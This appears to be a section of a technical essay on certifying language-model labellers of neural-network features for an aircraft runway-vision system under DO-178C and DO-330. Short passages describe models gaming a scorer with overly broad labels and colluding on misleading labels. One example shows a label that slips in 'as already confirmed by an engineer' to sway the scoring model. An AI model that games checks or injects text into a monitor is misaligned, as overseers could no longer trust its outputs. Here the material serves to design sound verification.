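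Better test pictures help only if the scorer can recognise what they show. A vision model that mistakes a tar-sealed crack for worn paint will accept the label "painted centreline stripes" for a picture of the crack. Using a different company's model as the scorer may not fix this, because language models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. When one model graded another, it tended to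 overrate models weaker than itself because it marked shared errors as correct.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this among models used as judges, which had to pick the better of two answers. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much statistical information as this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain and colleagues made ten judges by running five small open models with two kinds of prompt each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Across all the leading models tested, judges from different companies shared about as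 many errors as judges from the same company.

The effect on labels can be estimated by borrowing these figures. Suppose the explainer gets 8% of labels wrong, the scorer also errs 8% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. When the explainer is wrong, the chance that the scorer is wrong too is

0.08 + 0.56 × (1 − 0.08) = 0.60

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
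| Wrong labels that pass | 8% | 60% |
| *c* | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Share of passed labels that are wrong | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| Wrong labels left among 16,384 features | about 105 | about 780 |

An applicant who assumed that the explainer and the scorer make errors independently would underestimate the remaining errors by a factor of seven. The real correlation between their errors could be higher or lower, because writing a label is a different task from comparing two answers.

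The closest measurements for features come from Paulo and Belrose, whose intruder test uses no labels. Across 56 features, the larger models' results correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with one another and at 0.77 to 0.84 with those of human judges. This is weak evidence that the models share blind spots. Some features are hard for both models and people, and the human judges saw only 10 to 20 tests per feature, compared with 100 for the models. The smaller sample makes the human results noisier, which alone would lower their correlation with the models' results.

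A different kind of model may not make independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two models that choose from fixed answers, Jev and one other, and found that their errors correlated with those of language models. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. The paper notes that two such models are too few to generalise from, and that disagreement between the human raters may explain some of the apparent errors.

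The same problem could affect the document that presents the labels to the authority. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues had four language models review assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The models were useful assistants, but they sometimes invented problems or gave generic comments, and the researchers concluded that human reviewers were still needed.

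These shared errors are accidental. Researchers have also shown that language models are able to produce misleading labels in concert.

### Whether models favour their own answers

Some applicants would use one model as both explainer and scorer because one model is cheaper to qualify and maintain than two. This adds the risk of self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly.

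Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models used as judges favor their own output. They used criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contained commas or whether code passed a test. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass an output that failed a criterion if it was their own. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overrate its own output as that of unrelated models, which was the most extreme result. It was also the most accurate judge on that benchmark, at 97%, so the ratio is based on few errors. A committee of models from five families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

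A judge may pass its own wrong answer because the question is hard rather than because the answer is its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measuring how often the judge preferred the replacement. On average, the preference for replacements accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in reproductions of four earlier studies. After accounting for it, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

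The distinction affects what an applicant should do. A scorer from another family should help if the current one scores its own labels too generously. But if the scorer passes a wrong label because it can't tell tar from paint, another model with the same difficulty will pass it too. Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that this second problem is usually the larger one, and Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that using a scorer from a different company may do little to fix it.

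Hiding which model wrote a label is easy, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. In a medical evaluation, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that revealing the models' identities slightly reduced the bias, by about 8%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task without correct answers and found no self-preference when judges did not know who had made each selection. Telling a judge that a selection was its own raised the score even when this was untrue. An applicant might as well remove the names, but shouldn't count this as making the check independent of the label.

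### Labels tuned to the score

To improve a labeller's scores, engineers may generate several labels for each feature and keep the best, or train the explainer on labels that scored well. Heap and colleagues describe a 2024 project in which Choi and colleagues did both, using the top-scoring labels to train an explainer and a simulator that were cheap to run. This is fine during development, but using the same score to certify the result is circular.

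Suppose the label "painted centreline stripes" has a balanced accuracy of 0.85, and the explainer replaces it with "details on the runway surface". The new label fits every patch that activates the feature. Most of the other test patches show grass, sky or buildings, so the scorer correctly rejects 95% of them and balanced accuracy rises to 0.975. An explainer rewarded for balanced accuracy would learn to write broad labels like this, which are less useful as a trace. In a more extreme case, the two halves of Dingeto's small autoencoders developed private codes when trained together.

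A scorer trained on flawed test items can also learn the cues that give away the answers. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens activate a feature, using Neuronpedia's centred excerpts. A version trained without labels achieved 83% of the full model's score. When Chen ran the full model on excerpts cut at random positions, its score fell by 63%.

Choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) kept the scorer fixed and varied the text collection, the random choice of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the label. Together, these affected the scores more than the type of autoencoder did. In one model, the random choice of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the autoencoder for less than 7%. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped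 with the ten highest-scoring on another about as much as expected by chance. This instability was hidden in the average scores, which stayed fairly steady.

Van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing unreliable under every change they tried, even when they only paraphrased the label. They recommend repeating an evaluation with new random draws before relying on it. If a label wins on one draw and loses on the next, the applicant knows that the first score was partly luck. But a stable score can still be circular. As Chen points out, a giveaway present in every version of a test adds no variation, so repeating the evaluation can't detect it.

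### How much weight a flawed check still has

A shared flaw weakens evidence but doesn't necessarily void it. In the example with a correlation of 0.56, the explainer wrote about 1,310 wrong labels, and the scorer still caught about 530 of them. Authorities also accept evidence from human reviewers who trained together and share some assumptions. It would be unreasonable to ignore a check just because it isn't fully independent.

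That reply works for errors in general but not for errors that the explainer and the scorer share. If neither model can recognise tar, *c* is close to 1 for every label that omits tar, however many other mistakes the scorer catches. The applicant therefore has to choose controls that test for the specific flaws the two models share.

| Shared flaw | Control | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
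| The labelling and test pictures have the same gap | Test on other airports, and add tar, water and tyre marks in a simulator | Conditions nobody thought of |
| Boxes or cropping give away the answer | Match the boxes, crop at random, and report label-free and shuffled-label scores | Giveaways nobody looked for |
| The measure ignores broad labels | Use F1 or a similar measure, and test near misses | Rare causes |
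| An untrained network scores as well | Run the same pipeline on a copy with random weights | Features that are real but have the wrong label |
| The scorer repeats the explainer's errors | Add dissimilar models, and measure shared errors on cases with known answers | Errors that all the models make |
| Someone tuned the labels to the score | Fix the labels, then test them once on new pictures with a different measure | Faults that both measures miss |

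Adding dissimilar models can restore a good deal of independence. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the weaker models also made more mistakes of their own. On one dataset, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. For labels, the applicant could send every disagreement to an engineer instead of taking a vote, which would catch more of the explainer's errors but require more reviews.

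Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which errors the judges share. The runway engineers could use such a set to measure *c* directly. They would build 100 detectors that each respond to painted stripes and one hidden cause, such as tar, shadows or tyre marks. They would give each detector two labels, a complete one and one that names only the stripes, and run both through the normal check.

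Suppose 92 of the complete labels and 88 of the incomplete ones pass. Then *c* is 0.96, and a pass gives almost no evidence that a label is complete. The engineers add pictures of the hidden causes and a second scorer that can recognise them, then repeat the test with 100 new detectors. Now 90 complete labels and 27 incomplete ones pass, so *c* is 0.30. If 2% of the tool's labels omitted a cause before the check, about 0.6% of those that pass would still omit one, or roughly one label in 160. This estimate holds only for hidden causes like the ones the engineers built, and only if real features are no harder to label than the artificial ones.

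## Who verifies the explainer

If the scorer can share the explainer's flaws, somebody has to check the scorer, and the same doubt applies to whatever does that checking. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe a "self-referential validation loop" in which language models both write explanations of features and evaluate them. A critic could turn this into an argument that no applicant can ever qualify a labelling tool:

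1. A tool needs qualification if the applicant relies on its output and nobody verifies that output.
2. To qualify the tool, the applicant has to verify it.
3. With 16,384 features, only another model can do the verifying.
4. Nobody has verified that model either, so it needs qualification too, and the argument starts again.

### Where the argument fails

The first premise is a rule from DO-178C, but that rule covers tools engineers use to develop and verify airborne software. DO-330 has a separate, more lenient rule for tools that help qualify other tools.

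The next two premises use "verify" in different senses. Verifying a tool means testing it against its operational requirements, which the applicant can do on a sample. Engineers can check 299 labels in about 50 hours without help from a model. Scale is a problem only if they have to verify every label, and an applicant who did that would not need to qualify the tool.

A sample of 299 labels would probably miss the few that omit a hazardous cause, so somebody still has to search all the features. A conventional program can do some of the searching. It could remove each of the 16,384 features in turn from 1,000 test pictures and record how the heading estimate changes. This would take about 16 million runs of the network's later layers, or less than five hours at 1,000 runs a second.

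Engineers can test an unqualified scorer on labels they already know to be right or wrong, so the last premise is mistaken in treating an unqualified model as untestable. The regress stops wherever the right answer comes from something other than a model's judgement, such as a person, a measurement, a proof or a network built to behave in a known way. The difficulty is how much of the labeller's output these checks can cover.

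### DO-330's rule for tools that check tools

DO-178B had a regress of this kind. Pothon explains that a development tool had to meet the same objectives as the airborne software, including those in the section on tools, so any development tool used to build that tool had to meet them too. DO-330 replaced this rule with section 4.4.e, quoted in the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017).

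Under section 4.4.e, the developer or user assesses every tool that helps to build or check the main tool. A helper whose output nobody verifies needs the same TQL as the main tool if it could introduce an error into the main tool's output. It needs TQL-5 if it could only fail to detect an error in the main tool's life-cycle data (its requirements, test results and similar records). Criterion 2 does not apply to helpers, so relying on one more heavily does not raise its TQL.

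The Forum adds that section 4.4.e belongs to an objective that applies only from TQL-1 to TQL-4. If the main tool is at TQL-5, its helpers need no qualification.

| Level of the labeller | Scorer that grades the labeller's test results | Program that writes the explainer's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| TQL-5 | No qualification | No qualification |
| TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-4 |
| TQL-1 | TQL-5 | TQL-1 |

The regress therefore ends after at most two steps for checking tools. A labeller at TQL-4 needs a scorer at TQL-5, and whatever the applicant uses to test that scorer needs no qualification. When the labels serve only as a trace, the labeller is at TQL-5, and a language model could grade the labeller's qualification tests without being qualified itself.

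This exemption covers the scorer only while it helps to qualify the labeller. If the applicant also runs it on the 16,384 project labels and discards those it rejects, the scorer becomes part of the process that produces the certification evidence, and the applicant has to qualify it with the rest of the chain. Pothon makes the same distinction between a tool's use in the software life cycle and its use in the life cycle of another tool.

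### Whether the committee could have meant this

According to Pothon, the committee intended TQL-5 to be no more demanding than the old rules for verification tools, so as not to discourage their use. Exempting the helpers is consistent with that aim.

But Pothon's explanation of the exemption does not fit a language-model scorer well. Pothon writes that confidence at TQL-5 comes mainly from accurate and complete operational requirements and from representative tests, and less from the test environment. For a coding-standard checker, an engineer might write fifty files with known violations and use a script to compare the checker's reports with the list of those violations. The script only compares, because the engineer already knows the right answers, whereas a scorer that grades labels decides what the right answers are.

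The committee finished its work in 2011, long before language models could be used this way, so it probably did not consider the case. An authority could accept the exemption as written and still reject the evidence. The applicant has to show that the labeller meets its operational requirements, and a scorer's approval shows this only if there is some reason to think the scorer is accurate. The simplest solution is to measure how often the scorer is right on labels engineers have checked by hand, even though no rule requires it.

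An applicant should not rely on FTP1009 alone. The FAA and EASA recognise DO-330, but FTP1009 is a topic paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, which marks its topic papers as educational material. They are not the policy of RTCA, EUROCAE or any authority. Pothon also describes leaving the second tool unqualified as a proposal that the authority may or may not accept.

### Qualifying the scorer instead of the explainer

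An applicant could also leave the explainer unqualified and use a qualified scorer to check every label the explainer writes. FAQ D.7 in DO-330 discusses using a qualified tool to verify an unqualified one. Pothon notes that the FAQs are not new guidance, but an authority would probably expect an applicant to address the points in D.7.

For a trace, the scorer would need TQL-5, the same level the explainer would have needed, but the applicant could change the explainer freely. If the vendor retired the model, the engineers could switch to another and check its labels with the same scorer.

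The first consideration in FAQ D.7 is whether the qualified tool covers every objective that applies to the other tool's output. For code generators, Pothon recommends rewriting each requirement on the generator as a requirement to detect an error. For the labeller, one such requirement might be "The scorer shall reject a label if more than 2% of the patches that activate the feature do not show the concept." Pothon found it hard to write anything more than a general requirement for detecting code that nobody asked for. A cause that nobody thought of presents the same difficulty.

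A scorer also checks only labels. If the labels are used to choose which features to remove from the network, confirming a label does not show that removing the feature is safe.

The applicant must also run the scorer in the configuration that was qualified. For a language model, that configuration would include the prompt and the number of patches it is given.

*Common-cause avoidance* means preventing a single error from affecting both tools. FAQ D.7 suggests separate development teams and processes, a different technical approach, or both. It compares using a different technical approach to solving an equation by one method and checking the answer by another. Two language models given the same pictures are a poor example of different approaches, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The FAQ also warns that showing independent development may require more data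 about how the tools were built than qualification normally requires. Qualifying a TQL-5 tool requires no data from its vendor, but a claim that two models are independent might depend on training data the vendors keep secret.

Protection also applies between separate tools, so the unqualified tool must not be able to interfere with the qualified one. The explainer's label becomes part of the scorer's prompt, so the explainer could interfere even if the two models run on separate computers. For example, the label "painted stripes, as already confirmed by an engineer" could influence the scorer's verdict. The applicant could prevent this by having the explainer return only the number of a concept on the approved list, and having a small program convert that number into fixed wording.

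### Two explainers from different developers

Another option is to have two explainers label every feature and accept only the labels they agree on. In aircraft systems, two independent components can sometimes be developed to a lower assurance level than a single component. Pothon argues that this principle does not transfer directly to tools, because the two tools help produce one piece of software and do not back each other up in flight.

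For a trace, adding a second explainer would not reduce the qualification required. Pothon argues that unqualified tools earn no credit, however many are used. At least one explainer would therefore still need TQL-5, as it would alone. Pothon also notes that authorities have accepted two unqualified tools for simple jobs such as comparing files.

The benefit is greater when an applicant at Level A or B uses the labels to justify dropping tests. Pothon suggests that two dissimilar tools at TQL-5 might then replace one at TQL-4. The manufacturer that wanted to drop 300 test approaches to repaired runways could then avoid needing the TQL-4 data that a language-model vendor cannot supply.

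To claim this, the manufacturer would have to show that it had prevented both explainers from making the same error. Pothon would not allow them to share code libraries, and doubts that two tools are dissimilar if they are written in the same programming language. Two explainers that label features from the same autoencoder, using the same pictures, share far more than a library. For example, if the pictures contain no tar, neither explainer's labels will mention it.

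The manufacturer could train a second autoencoder on separately collected pictures, but its features would not correspond one to one with the first autoencoder's, so engineers would have to compare conclusions, such as "no feature responds to tar", instead of individual labels. They might also need information about the two models' training to show that the models are dissimilar, so avoiding TQL-4 might still require asking the vendors for data.

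Pothon's levels are one author's proposal. The Forum for Aeronautical Software discussed the subject, failed to reach a consensus and withdrew its planned paper, so Pothon published this analysis independently in 2015. The Forum's *FTP1018 DO-330/ED-215 Section 11.5 Dissimilar Tools* (2017) later settled the narrower point that dissimilar tools change the need for qualification and the level required, but are not an alternative to qualification. It does not give any levels. Pothon concludes that the benefits are generally very low.

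### Human review

Human review can end the regress because authorities already accept it as verification. DECODE tests how far a few experts' judgement can scale. Kim and colleagues built a program that helps researchers sort features by whether their explanations are sound and, if not, what went wrong. They tried it on 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model.

Three language models each explained every feature. Nobody knew the right answers, so the program grouped similar phrases from the three explanations and treated agreement as a sign of reliability. Because models can make the same mistake, it also displayed three scores for each explanation. One of the models that wrote the explanations also produced two of those scores.

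Three experts each spent about two hours sorting features into categories such as "well explained", "missed context" and "noisy activation" (no coherent pattern). Each expert made between 138 and 168 decisions, usually taking about a minute or less per decision. A classifier then extended each expert's decisions to the remaining features.

Kim and colleagues measured the results against a reference set of the 233 features to which at least one expert had given a final category by hand. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over the categories so that rare categories count as much as common ones.

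| Source of the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Scores alone, without experts | 0.36 |
| One expert and the classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert's decisions by hand | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| The classifier's extensions of them | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The experts were much better at spotting incoherent features than the program was using scores alone. The program identified only 10% of these features and accepted 58% as well explained, while the experts and their classifiers identified 67% to 87%. In a certification project, many of the features the program accepted would have received a meaningless trace.

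The combined result of 0.62 covers only features that an expert examined, so it provides little evidence about the other 16,151. The reference set is also not independent of language models, because one of the researchers decided the final categories after reading a model's reasons for its own choices. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the set reflects that researcher's interpretation and is not ground truth.

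"Missed context" is the category closest to a label that omits tar. Each expert assigned it by hand only two or three times before the classifier applied it to hundreds of features. All three experts found this stage the hardest. One read the models' shared explanation before the examples and later had to reverse three decisions. The runway engineers should therefore look at the pictures before they read the label.

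Reviewing labels need not be expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used paid online raters to compare five methods of explaining vision neurons, and cut the estimated cost from $108,000 to $720, partly by showing raters the most informative pictures. But the study was comparing methods, not approving every label. Online raters also may not know what a sealed crack looks like, so someone who maintains runways would be a better choice to review labels of that kind.

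### Test networks with known functions

The right answer can also come from how a network was built. Korznikov and colleagues know which eight neurons are active in each layer of their children's-story model and what each one adds to the output, so they can check whether an autoencoder finds those neurons.

The test compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The autoencoder direction closest to each true neuron had an average similarity of 0.465. A *transcoder*, which learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the output from itself, reached 0.709. An applicant could use a test like this to choose between the two before writing any labels.

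We can know what a neuron adds to the output without knowing what it means in words. Korznikov and colleagues relied on a language model to label and score the neurons' meanings, apart from 20 neurons they examined themselves. Their network therefore provides true directions but not a full set of true labels, so testing an explainer against it would bring back part of the regress.

To get true labels, the engineers need networks with built-in causes, like the detectors for stripes and tar described earlier. They could plant 300 such causes, run the labeller and count how many it names. If the labeller picks from a fixed list, a program can compare its choices with the engineers' record, so nobody has to trust a scorer.

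These tests can also show which errors no explainer could avoid. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that an autoencoder cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data without further assumptions. If every sealed crack in the training pictures runs beside a painted stripe, one direction may represent both. The engineers could plant this pattern, then add pictures of cracks without stripes and see whether the labeller improves.

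Real features may still be harder to label than planted ones. A labeller that recognises tar in a simple detector may miss it in a feature that also responds weakly to ten other things.

### Programs that change a feature

A label often implies how the network will behave if someone changes the feature, and a conventional program can test this. For each test picture, the program runs the network normally, runs it again with the feature removed and calculates:

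Δ = heading error without the feature − heading error with the feature

If feature 2,071 detects painted stripes and helps the network find the centreline, Δ should be positive. The figures below are invented.

| Test pictures | Error with the feature | Error without it | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh paint | 0.4° | 0.7° | +0.3° |
| Repaired runway | 0.9° | 0.5° | −0.4° |

The negative result on repaired runways contradicts the label, and the program can detect that contradiction without a language model. Engineers can write requirements for this program, trace its code to them and test it, so they could qualify it much like any other verification tool.

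The main problem is interpreting a small effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a test on GPT-2 features that respond to particular names. The model had to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". When the answer was a feature's name, removing that feature reduced the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.67, from about 3.7. Removing it had almost no effect on other sentences. The features did what their labels implied, yet the model still got 98% of answers right with fifteen of them removed at once.

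Networks often represent the same thing in several places, so removing one feature may change very little. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour known to be connected with it. If an engineer recorded feature 9,388, the hangar feature, as harmless because Δ was close to zero, the record could be wrong because a second feature might have compensated for the removal.

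The alternative is *steering*, which means strengthening the feature and observing the output. This works even when other features carry the same information, but it can push the network into states that never occur in normal use. *Many Are My Names* therefore considers only the direction and consistency of an effect, not its size. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) adds that a single steering run can mislead. A feature labelled as an AI model's disclaimers about itself produced a noticeably different kind of text at higher strengths. The runway program should therefore try several strengths and report all the results.

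An interpretability tool's code can also have bugs. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an autoencoder had learned a feature pointing in the opposite direction from the true one. The first version of the steering code was written as if the directions matched, so it steered the wrong way and measured an effect of exactly zero. A test on a network with a known answer exposed the error. On a real network, engineers might have concluded that the feature did nothing.

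Engineers can look for such bugs by making a change to the input whose effect they already know. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) deletes the only positive or negative word from sentences that express an opinion. It then checks, in order, whether the model's output moves the right way, whether the method finds the features that changed, and whether removing those features has the effect the method predicts. The runway engineers could draw the same runway approach with and without a crack sealed with tar. If the heading estimate stays the same, that pair of pictures cannot test whether the checker can detect the effect of tar.

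Programs can also test what activates a feature. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) builds inputs from the concept a label names and measures the neuron's response. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes positive, negative and borderline examples and runs them through the network. The agent revises the label up to three times by default, stopping if the label reaches 80% accuracy and 85% confidence. The activations are measurements that no model's explanation can change. But a language model still chooses the examples, so it can omit tar from the test, as it did from the label.

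### Labels that a program can run

A label written as an exact condition needs no model to interpret it. For feature 2,071, the condition might be:

if the feature is active, painted stripes cover at least 5% of the patch

Because a flight simulator can record what it draws, a short program can test the condition on every patch, counting each patch with tar and no paint as a violation. The program tests the condition the same way no matter who or what proposed it, so the applicant could qualify the program and leave the explainer unqualified.

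A condition stops the regress only if a program can decide whether an input meets it. Structured wording alone does not ensure this. *Semantic Regexes* used the language model GPT-4o-mini both to write its structured labels and to evaluate them.

This kind of check works well with many features. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) derives guarantees that the concept which best fits a neuron on test data will also fit it well beyond that data. The guarantee weakens as the list of possible concepts grows. A standard bound from statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how slowly this happens. With *n* independent patches for each feature, *k* concepts and *m* features, every measured success rate is within ε of its true value with 95% confidence if:

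ε = √[ln(2km / 0.05) / 2n]

With 10,000 activating patches and 60 concepts, ε is about 2 percentage points for one feature and only about 3 for all 16,384 features together. But the guarantee covers only conditions like those in the test data, so it does not apply to repaired runways if the simulator never produced any.

The condition also has to use things the simulator records, as in "paint covers 5% of the patch." A condition like "the surface looks worn" is hard to check. An engineer still has to decide whether the condition justifies tracing the feature to the requirement.

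A proof can go further than any set of test pictures. In the *compact proofs* method, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes, a verifier program takes the network's weights θ and an explanation E and calculates a lower limit on accuracy:

accuracy ≥ V(θ, E)

The limit has to hold in the worst case, so a wrong explanation produces a low limit instead of a false one. The explainer would therefore need to be useful, but the verifier would not have to trust it. If an explanation of a runway network left out tar, the verifier could not assume that tar had no effect, and the limit would fall.

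Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of how small networks find the largest number in a list to prove limits on the networks' performance. They wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on networks from 151 training runs. More faithful explanations gave tighter limits, and shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network. The main obstacle was small deviations from the explained method that followed no pattern. A proof must allow for the worst case of each deviation, and these allowances add up.

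A runway network is far more complicated, and "correct on every possible camera picture" is hard even to define. An applicant might do better to prove something narrower about the features. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) reports that slight changes to the input could change which features were dominant in five families of language models. It gives a method for calculating a guaranteed upper limit on how far an interpretable replacement network can depart from the original under such changes. Taking this limit into account when training the replacement made the limit much tighter. Such a limit is evidence that the features are faithful to the original network, but not that their labels are correct.

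### Who would do the work

None of these checks covers all the verification and validation that TQL-5 requires.

| Check | What it can support | What it cannot support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Validation of the requirements, and an error rate from a sample | A search of every feature for rare causes | Expert time, about 50 hours for 299 labels |
| Test networks | Verification against known answers | A claim that real features are as easy to label | Building and training the networks |
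| Programs that change features | Verification of predicted effects for every feature | A complete list of what activates a feature | Computing time, and testing the program |
| Executable labels | Verification of what activates each feature, for recorded concepts | Validation of the concepts or the operating conditions | A detailed simulator |
| Proofs | A worst-case limit for defined inputs | Labels for a network of realistic size, so far | Specialist research |

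According to Pothon's summary of DO-330, the developer of a commercial tool tests it against general requirements, while the user adds requirements for the project, validates the tool and deals with the authority. A language-model vendor has probably never written requirements for labelling runway features, so the applicant would have to do nearly all of this work. The vendor could help most by keeping a fixed version of the model available. A company that sells verification tools could develop the program that checks executable labels, since several manufacturers could use it.

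DO-330 does not require an independent assessor at TQL-5. At TQL-1 and TQL-2, the people who developed the tool should not write its operational test cases, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1041 Independence Meaning* (2024). An applicant could sensibly adopt this separation for a labeller at any level. If an outside laboratory built the test networks and kept the planted causes secret, nobody could adjust the explainer's prompt to find them. The laboratory could also test labellers for several manufacturers, as long as it planted new causes each time.

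The authority would review the applicant's plan and decide whether the evidence justified the credit, but it would not normally run these checks itself. It could ask to see the cases in which the checks disagreed. For example, two language models and an engineer might approve the label "painted centreline stripes" for feature 2,071, while a program's measurements might show that removing the feature improved the heading estimate on repaired runways. The applicant would then have to explain the measurement before relying on the trace.
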